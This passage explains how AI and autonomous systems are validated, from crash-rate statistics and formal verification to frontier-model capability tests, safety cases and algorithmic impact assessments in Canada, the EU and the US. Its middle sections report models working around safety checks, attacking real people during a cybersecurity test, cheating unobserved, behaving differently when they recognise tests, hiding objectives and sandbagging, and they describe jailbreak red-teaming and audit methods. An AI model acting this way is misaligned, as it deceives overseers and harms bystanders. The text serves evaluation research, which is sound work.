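**Changed conditions.** If a car has 0.2 crashes per million miles on dry roads and 2 in heavy rain, its overall rate is about 0.22 in a city where 1% of its driving is in heavy rain. The same car's rate is 0.56 in a city where the share is 20%. Waymo's record comes from cities without much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Conditions can also change in cities where the cars already operate. Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta after its cars had trouble with floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human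 Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

**Software updates.** Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software. The company is right that splitting them up would leave too little data on each, but the pooled rate may not describe the version now on the road. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that the cars have become more "confidently assertive" after years of seeming too polite. If a new version drove 10 million miles without a serious-injury crash, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per million miles by the rule of three, which is worse than the overall human benchmark of 0.21. It would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to get below that benchmark. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it could collect this evidence fairly quickly, but passengers would already be riding in the new version. The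 company therefore relies on separate tests and a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before it releases a version.

**Dependent trials.** The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. An engineer who runs 3,000 simulations without a failure might claim an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. But if the runs were ten slight variations on each of 300 scenarios, they contain less information than 3,000 separate scenarios would. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same cluster. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 180.

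Every car in a self-driving fleet runs similar software, so a fault that appears only in an unusual situation can affect all of them on the same day, whereas human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately. A long clean record may mean that the fleet drives well, or that it has not yet met a situation in which it fails.

### What a mathematical proof can add

In formal verification, engineers describe the system and a required property mathematically. They then prove, without sampling, that the property holds for every input in a stated range.

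A tiny network might receive a car's speed, v, and its distance to an obstacle, d, and calculate max(0, 2v − d). The car brakes when the result is above 5. If v is between 8 and 10 metres per second and d is between 4 and 6 metres, the smallest possible result is 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, so the car always brakes. This proof covers every combination of speed and distance in those ranges, including the infinitely many that a million test runs would leave unchecked.

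Real networks chain together many such steps. A survey by Strong, Barrett, Kochenderfer and others covers methods that work out the range of possible outputs, use optimisation, or search through the possible cases. These methods are sound, meaning they never certify a false property, but some fail to certify properties that are true. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, a method that tracks each term separately will calculate that x − x is between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Over many layers, such ranges can grow too wide to prove anything. More exact methods avoid this but can take too long to be practical on a large network. Corso and colleagues note that the complexity of autonomous systems often rules out formal verification.

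A partial proof can still be useful. If engineers prove that the braking software responds correctly to every possible distance reading, they can focus their simulations on the sensors and other drivers. They can also repeat the proof after each software update without waiting for millions of miles of driving.

However, the proof applies to the real world only if it describes that world accurately. Engineers can state exactly what the car should do when a sensor reports an obstacle six metres away, but nobody has an exact mathematical definition of every camera image that contains a pedestrian. A proof that the car brakes for every pedestrian it detects does not cover the ones it fails to detect, so engineers still have to test the car to estimate how often it misses one.

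## Validating the safety of general-purpose AI models

The failures of a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can be much harder to count than car crashes. Its operating conditions include anything people choose to type, so within a few minutes it may draft a letter, repair a program and answer a question about viruses. An answer that helps a medical student might also help someone planning a poisoning.

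A failure rate measured on test prompts therefore depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of bluntly worded requests and 20% of cleverly disguised ones. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 10.5%, while a set with 95% blunt requests gives just under 2%. Neither figure can be taken as the rate in real use, because nobody knows the mix there, and the mix changes as soon as someone posts a successful disguise online. The rule of three doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the trials resemble future use, whereas people who want to misuse a model search for inputs on which it fails. The worst outcomes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, are also too severe for a developer to wait for them to happen and count them.

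Developers of the most capable models have mostly turned to asking whether a model could give serious help in causing a particular catastrophe and, if so, what would stop it.

### From a threat to a decision

The usual procedure is to name a threat, set a capability threshold, elicit the model's best performance, attack the safeguards, decide whether to release the model, and monitor it afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, shows each step. Both names refer to the same model, but Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

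Anthropic names two threats from chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, a model gives significant help with a known weapon to someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. In CB-2, a well-funded team developing a new weapon uses the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Testers can work out from these definitions whom to recruit and what to compare the model with, which they could not do from a broad label such as "misuse in biology".

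A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a threat calls for stronger safeguards. A model crosses CB-2, for example, if it can do the work of scarce specialists. No test measures that directly, so Anthropic uses substitute tests and decides in advance which scores are "notable". For known weapons, these include scores above 0.80 on two long virology tasks and at least 0.221, the experts' average, on a set of virology questions with images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the tasks and 0.58 on the questions. Anthropic concluded only that the model "may" have crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, because doing well on a substitute test does not prove the ability to make a weapon. It plans to retire another of these tests because it doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work in a laboratory.

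A model can score low because it lacks an ability, or because it refused, lacked the right tools or got poor instructions. Testers therefore try to draw out its best performance, which they call elicitation. Anthropic did much of this work with a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and gave it web search and research tools. This version still sometimes refused or underperformed, but Anthropic judged that this did not affect its conclusions.

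Experts then developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant it added nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered the rare insights of a world-leading expert. No expert gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, so the rating evidently depends a good deal on the rater.

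In a less hazardous exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist who had a doctorate with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

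Tests like these show the minimum a model can do, and someone may get more out of it later. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, ran the earlier Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. To assess Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, METR had ten working days of access to the model but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

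Because Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 abilities, its safety depends heavily on safeguards. These include classifiers, which are programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones, and rewards for people who report ways around them. Red-teamers, specialists who attack these defences, look especially for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules.

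Such an attack usually yields a measure of effort rather than a failure rate. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes tests by its AI Security Institute (AISI). Between model generations, the time AISI's red-teamers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, but they still found some way to bypass every system they tested. Several hours of expert work would deter a casual user but would do less to stop a determined group, and one person who succeeds can share the method. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is reassuring only to the extent that skilled people looked hard for one.

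Anthropic then weighed all the evidence together, without a formula. It judged that with safeguards for CB-1 in place, the remaining risk was low but "not negligible". It also judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch, but it still restricted access to some biology research.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the next model, released in November, had not crossed CB-2 either. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, another recent model. Mowshowitz asks how much higher the estimate would have had to be to change the verdict. If nobody sets a limit beforehand, a company can accept each modest increase in turn.

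Developers and critics can still disagree about whether a model crosses a numerical threshold. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. One reason it gave for placing Mythos 5.1 below that threshold was that it had not seen AI double the pace of its own progress for a sustained period. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Because the central estimate is just under 2 but the range extends well above it, the conclusion depends on whether the company must show that the model is below the threshold or a critic must show that it is above. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic reached the wrong conclusion.

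After release, developers watch for problems that the tests missed. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around a safety check to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. At a million responses a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 100 cases daily, so the importance of the figure depends on what the checks protect. Incidents can also change developers' earlier conclusions. After disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low".

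### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case must explain why the evidence justifies releasing a system, which a list of test results alone doesn't do. It consists of claims that must be true for the system to be safe enough, evidence such as test results, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways.

In a 2024 paper titled *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed using such cases for advanced AI. They sorted the possible arguments by the reason a catastrophe would not happen: the model is unable to cause one, outside measures would prevent it, the model can be trusted despite its abilities, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Researchers at the UK's AISI contributed that year to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which sets out how a developer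 could argue that a model is unable to give dangerous help with cyberattacks. In 2025 Clymer and several AISI researchers published an example safety case for models that do have dangerous abilities. In it, a developer measures how much effort red-teamers need to get past the safeguards, then uses that figure to estimate how much misuse would remain.

Anthropic's findings on biology can be arranged as a small safety case for the claim that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. In this safety case, the claim follows if four narrower claims are all true.

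| Narrower claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the work that requires rare specialists | Experts tried the model on every stage of weapons development | An expert identifies an essential stage that the tests left out |
| The testers saw the model's best performance | They removed its safeguards and gave it search and research tools | Someone gets much better work from the same model with different tools or more time |
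| That performance falls short of a leading specialist's | No expert gave it the top rating, and it made errors that only experts caught | Generalists using the model repeatedly match leading specialists on this kind of work |
| The model did not deliberately hold back | Anthropic's monitoring of the model in use found no deliberate underperformance | The model does worse when it recognises a test of dangerous abilities |

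The third claim is the weakest part of the argument. The crop disease exercise came fairly close to refuting it, but the exercise involved only five teams and a defensive task, and the specialists noticed some technical problems that the model had missed.

Small doubts also add up. If a reader is 90% sure of each of the four narrower claims, and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If they aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. If one of the four were false, the main claim might still be true, but this argument would no longer support it.

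Companies have begun to publish documents of this kind. The section on misalignment in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that the company has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the report, so they could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence presented but could not check that evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

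Anthropic lists as a limitation in its report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken several of its claims.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a car's brakes, a language model might perform better because it is being tested, and its test results would then be poor evidence of how it behaves in use. This is the most serious objection to the validation procedure, since almost every step depends on tests.

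Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives the same figure.

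A model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. The 96% is also hard to interpret without the equivalent figure for real tasks. If the model had the same suspicion in 90% of its real tasks, any effect on its behaviour would appear in both settings, and the tests would still be a fair guide. If the figure for real tasks were 5%, the model could behave well whenever it was suspicious and badly otherwise, and testers would see almost none of the bad behaviour.

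Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looked for signs that this suspicion had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts showed such signs, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, but objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount the good results.

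Results from other experiments differ. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made hardly any difference (57% without it and 53% with it). The drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously, although the experiment took only a couple of days and compared the models on a single artificial task, and the post calls its results very tentative.

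In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The models had to respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in the middle of long tasks, and unexpectedly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong. These results suggest that a model's guess about what the examiner wants can matter more than its knowledge that it is being tested, and that a test can make a model look worse than it is.

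Models also respond differently to different users. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published a study of this in August 2026 and found that the average effects were small. That is mildly reassuring about test results in general, but a small average can hide a large effect on a few people. If a model were 30 percentage points more likely to give dangerous help to one user in 100 and treated everyone else alike, the average would move by only 0.3 points. A safety test that uses only one type of invented user could miss this effect.

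In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models recognise the test. The improvement should carry over to real use if it comes from training, but it may not if the models are recognising the test.

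### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real work. This removes the obvious signs of a test, but models keep getting better at detecting the rest. Testers also can't safely reproduce the situations that matter most, such as a real opportunity to help with a weapon.

Developers can compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen do. OpenAI has started to track the gap between the two. This comparison is the most direct check available, but developers can make it only after people have begun using the model, and it works only for situations common enough to appear in usage records.

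A third approach is to find the pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to recognising a test, suppress it and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with earlier models, their behaviour became somewhat worse, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made them look safer than they were. However, suppressing one pattern may disturb others, so researchers also need to suppress an unrelated pattern and compare the results. The method requires white-box access (the ability to inspect and alter a model's internals), which most outside testers lack.

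Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This is becoming less reliable because newer models can do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do this could presumably also recognize that it is in a test without its written reasoning showing it.

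The simplest remedy is to change how people interpret test results. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. Good behaviour from a suspicious model deserves less weight, since the suspicion may be the reason for it. This rule stops developers from explaining away bad results, but it doesn't establish how much weight to give a good one.

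For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and concluded that current oversight, including audits before release, rests on foundations that are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them. They recommended that developers track and report these changes. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these foundations were weakening, some faster than expected.

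### Testing the examiners with planted flaws

Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size to test whether their bias audit could detect them. Researchers have used the same idea to measure how often examiners miss a hidden flaw in a model.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could uncover a language model's hidden objective. They trained the model to pursue and conceal this objective: giving the kinds of answers it believed the automated scoring system used in its training would rate highly, even when users wanted something else. Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to investigate the model. Three teams found it, using the training data, the model's internals and its answers to carefully chosen questions. The fourth team, which had only black-box access, did not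 find it.

Four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. A single failure is also not enough to prove that limited access caused it, although the three successful teams did use the access that the fourth lacked.

A detection rate makes it possible to say what a clean result is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and that examiners find 75% of such flaws and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to:

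(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) ≈ 2.7%

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw. If auditors would detect such a flaw only 13% of the time, an audit that finds nothing lowers that chance only to 8.8%. The 13% figure comes from a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had an AI agent investigate a model with a deliberately planted objective. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents working in parallel raised this to 42%.

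An AISI-led study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), tested whether examiners could detect models that deliberately underperform, which bears directly on the fourth claim in the small safety case. One group prepared five models, some of which hid part of their ability, and another group tried to identify them. The others were normal, so that an examiner could not get a perfect score by accusing every model. The examiners could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. Further training on correct examples consistently brought out the hidden ability, but testers must already have such examples, and the training can also teach a model new abilities.

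*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it when asked. With that many models, researchers can compare the tools examiners use. Some tools that worked well on their own did little to help an AI agent carry out a whole investigation.

All these detection rates apply to flaws that researchers knew how to plant. A flaw that develops by accident during training may be more entangled with the rest of the model, or may appear only in situations that no examiner thinks to try. The 2.7% in the example is therefore correct only if real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, and nobody has yet collected enough real ones to check.

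## Assessing effects on society before a system is used

A system can harm people even when it works exactly as its designers intended. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report from the research institute Data & Society, gives facial recognition as an example. If the software confuses two faces, the police may arrest the wrong person, a fault that better testing could catch. But even if the software never makes a mistake, people may stay away from a protest because they know the police can identify them. Error rates would not measure this second harm, so somebody has to forecast it.

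An impact assessment is useful when its forecast reaches the people who decide whether to use the system while they can still choose. For example, managers at a supermarket chain considering a program that scores job applications could buy it, buy it but have recruiters read a random sample of low-scoring applications, or go without it. If they have already signed a five-year contract, or would buy the program whatever the assessors found, even an accurate forecast might make no difference to any applicant.

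### The ten parts of an impact assessment

Data & Society compared impact assessments in fields from the environment to privacy and found that they all share ten components, which fit under five questions.

| Question | Components | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Who has authority? | Sources of legitimacy, actors and forum, catalysing event, time frame | Which law or policy requires the assessment, who can demand answers from the chain, what triggers the work and when it takes place |
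| Who assesses, and how? | Assessors, method | Whether the chain, the vendor or an outsider does the work, and whether they use a questionnaire, interviews or tests |
| What counts as an effect? | Impacts | Which measurements stand for the harm, such as a gap in error rates between men and women |
| Whom do the assessors consult? | Public consultation, public access | Whether applicants can comment before the purchase and read the result afterwards |
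| What redress follows? | Harms and redress | Whether a wrongly rejected applicant can get a person to read the application |

The "actor" is the organisation that has to explain itself, and the "forum" is whoever can question it and demand changes. If the chain writes an assessment but shows it to nobody outside the company, there is no forum.

Data & Society also distinguishes impacts from harms. An impact is something institutions have agreed to measure so that they can act on it, while a harm is what happens to people. If a hiring algorithm has unequal error rates for men and women, that inequality is an impact, and the harm is that someone unfairly misses out on a job. Assessors should therefore identify the harms before choosing what to measure. The institute found that none of the algorithmic impact assessments adopted or proposed by 2021 adequately covered all ten components.

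### Scoring a system in Canada

Since 2019, Canada has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any automated system that makes or helps make an administrative decision about a client. The assessment is a questionnaire that the department fills in itself. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, updated in May 2026, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77.

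The points from the risk questions add up to the raw impact score. If the mitigation score is at least 62 points, or 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise, the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system falls into.

Suppose a federal department buys the supermarket chain's hiring program to shortlist applicants for clerical jobs. The maximum scores below are the government's, and the other scores are invented.

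| Risk area | Maximum | Score | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 11 | Applicants include groups that face discrimination |
| System | 17 | 8 | An outside company built and configured it |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 | The method is a trade secret and hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 4 | The decision concerns employment |
| Impact | 52 | 28 | A wrong score can cost someone months of income |
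| Data | 55 | 30 | The program reads personal information in scanned documents |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **91** | |

The raw score is 91 out of 169, or 54%, which is Level III. With a mitigation score of 61, the program stays at Level III. If the department earns one more mitigation point, perhaps for keeping a log of changes to the model, the raw score is reduced by 15% to 77.35, or 46%, and the program drops to Level II.

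The level determines the department's duties. The main ones in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* are:

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expert review | Final decision | Special approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
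| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

Other duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers early, monitoring results and telling people how to challenge a decision. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A November 2024 draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the main steps in the table but added two requirements at Levels I and II: an assistant deputy minister must approve the system, and humans must be able to override it.

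In the invented case, the extra mitigation point allows the program to reject applicants without a person making the final decision. This is partly reasonable, since a well-managed system needs less supervision. But the deduction is all or nothing, and the department awards itself the points. Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still qualify for the deduction by earning 62 of the other 67.

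The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it generally means that a department that hasn't investigated a risk scores as if the risk were small. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) partly addresses this by adding "unsure" as an answer to some questions, such as whether the training data contain biases, and requiring an explanation.

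### What the published assessments contain

*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them for systems used by the immigration department. The government's first register of its AI systems, released in November 2025, lists 409, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026). The assessments therefore describe a small part of the government's AI. The difference between the two counts does not prove that departments skipped hundreds of assessments, because they are 15 months apart and the directive covers only systems that help make decisions about clients.

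Benoit Deshaies, an official who helps to oversee the process, told Kaye that the assessments had improved since 2019 but still varied in quality. IT departments often ran the early ones, and Deshaies suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights might be poorly equipped for the job. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises a completed assessment of a tool that evaluates employee reviews. The department had answered yes or no to questions such as whether the stakes were very high, with little discussion of why the tool might go wrong.

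The most detailed study concerns a system that groups applications for temporary visas by complexity and approves the eligibility of some straightforward applicants. Only immigration officers can refuse an application, and they don't see the system's analysis. The department's assessment put the system at Level II and rated its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system cannot refuse anyone.

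*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared this assessment with applicants' discussions on Reddit. Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions called for a long answer, and many of the documents it mentioned, including those on bias testing, were not public. The applicants wrote at length about waiting. One, who was pregnant, had reapplied for a visa for her parents so that they could support her around the birth, and feared that another refusal would hurt their future chances. Others tried to work out from strangers' experiences how much money in the bank was enough.

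This is limited evidence of harm. About 5% of the 3,227 posts (roughly 160) concerned temporary visas, and the researchers do not treat them as representative of public opinion. The posts also can't show that the sorting system made anyone wait longer, because applicants might have waited even longer without it. They do show that the assessment gave little attention to a burden that applicants cared about. Departments have to estimate how long a decision's effects could last, but the 2025 questionnaire covers the time taken to reach the decision mainly as a matter of service standards.

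Publishing the assessments has still been useful. The immigration department's assessments are the main public source of information about its automated systems, according to Kaye. Alongside one assessment, the department published an analysis of how a work-permit tool affected different groups. Immigration lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. One of the lawyers, William Tao, had criticised the assessment process but called this disclosure "unheard of".

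### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not the company that built it. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to set the terms of life and health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt.

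The Act classes hiring software as high-risk. Under Article 27, a city council using such a program would have to carry out an assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same program would not, because it is neither a public body nor a provider of public services.

The deployer must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, and which groups the system is likely to affect. The deployer must also set out the specific risks to those groups, its arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The assessment does not assign a score or level. The deployer sends the results to a national supervisory authority but does not need its approval before using the system.

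Many deployers must already carry out a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR requires one when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation must also judge whether its use of the data is necessary and proportionate, which Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not expressly require. If the risk would remain high despite safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the processing. An Article 27 assessment focuses on the people the system affects, whether or not it holds data about them. For instance, a wrong decision about a parent's benefits also harms the children. Where the two assessments overlap, the deployer can build on its data protection assessment instead of repeating the work.

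Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect six days earlier, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 27 covers, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery. A council that starts using a hiring program in early 2027 may therefore still need a data protection assessment, but it will not yet need an Article 27 assessment.

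### Duties in the United States

The main federal duty applies to the government's own AI. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, gave agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that significantly affect people's rights or access to services. Before using such a system, an agency must assess its purpose, expected benefits, data and potential effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone who did not work on the system must review it, and an official must accept the remaining risk in writing. An agency that cannot meet the requirements is supposed to stop using the system unless it obtains a waiver.

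California's privacy regulations go further into the private sector. Since January 2026, businesses covered by the state's privacy law have had to assess the risks before they use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, including hiring. For uses that began earlier, they have until the end of 2027. The stated aim is to restrict or prohibit the use of personal information where the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. If the supermarket chain operated in California, it would probably have to do an assessment, because no person reads the applications its program ranks in the bottom nine-tenths.

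### Measurable impacts, self-assessment and late consultation

The people who write an assessment tend to count what their organisation can easily measure. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues studied the history of impact assessments in other fields and, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), warned of a distinct risk that organisations would define impacts in terms that made sense internally but were far from the harms people experienced. The supermarket chain, for example, can compare the selection rates of men and women in an afternoon, but it has no figures on people whom every large employer in the region turns away.

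An organisation needs some kind of measurement before it can act, and Metcalf and colleagues don't suggest abandoning assessments. They want the measurements to be as close as possible to the harms, with help from the people affected. For the visa system, that could be as simple as comparing how long applicants from each country waited before and after its introduction, using dates the immigration department already has.

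Self-assessment is harder to fix. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that regulators will have to rely on companies' cooperation, because much of the necessary information is known only to the people building a system. Companies also want to make money, and a frank forecast of harm could help someone sue them. Selbst therefore expects assessments to have difficulty, at least in the short term, getting companies to deal with harms early. But he thinks lawmakers can still learn from the records that assessments produce, even if compliance is patchy. The Canadian immigration lawyers' experience supports his view that the records can be useful, although it involves a government department with a duty to publish. Article 27 has no general requirement that private companies publish their assessments.

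Canada brings in outside experts to review a system only if its impact score is high enough. In an older published example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a program for managing a backlog of benefit claims had a raw score of 30, which put it at Level I. It therefore needed no peer review, no analysis of its effects on different groups and no notice to the public. The score may well have been right, but if it was too low, the error also ruled out the expert review that might have caught it. Reviewing a random sample of Level I systems would be an inexpensive way to find out how often scores are too low.

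Consultation with affected people often comes after the important choices have been made. By the time a deployer starts its Article 27 assessment, another company has usually built the system. People who will be subject to it can still influence whether the deployer uses it, where it sets the cut-off and how they can appeal, but they have little say over what the system predicts. Article 27 does not require the deployer to consult them, although the Act's preamble encourages it where appropriate.

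Canada's process begins earlier, at the start of the design phase. Departments must say whether they have considered an alternative without automation, whether they will consult the clients the system will affect most and, if not, why not. They may answer no. For the visa system, the immigration department consulted academics, the privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers. Lawyers know the process well, but they mostly meet applicants who can afford a lawyer. Applicants abroad are difficult to consult, but the Reddit study suggests that a department could learn a good deal by reading what they write.

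Early consultation also has a drawback. Before a design exists, people have little to comment on, so the department may hear only general hopes and fears. Consulting twice would address this. The first round would cover whether to automate the decision at all, and the second would cover a working prototype, before the department commits to buying or launching it.

### What would show that an assessment changed a decision

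When the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sought views for the third review of its directive, stakeholders asked it to examine whether the existing requirements were effective. The Secretariat can't judge this by counting completed forms, because a department could fill in every form correctly and still launch its system exactly as planned.

Canadian departments already produce some of the evidence needed. They complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, but they only have to publish the second version. If they published both, readers could see whether a department had, for example, dropped a data source or added a way to appeal. A lower score alone would not be enough evidence, because the department could have answered the same questions more generously.

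Another clue would be an unusual number of mitigation scores just above the 80% line. If far more departments scored 62 than 61, the threshold would evidently be influencing them. Some might have added a real safeguard to reach it and others reinterpreted a question, so someone would have to check whether the safeguards existed. Twenty-two assessments are too few for this kind of analysis.

A written recommendation with a written response is better evidence. The National Research Council's review of the visa system suggested trying more complex models than the system's decision trees. The immigration department kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain, but outsiders can see what it considered and judge its reasons. Organisations could go further by stating in advance which findings would make them redesign or abandon a system. The supermarket chain's managers could do this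 before they see any forecast.

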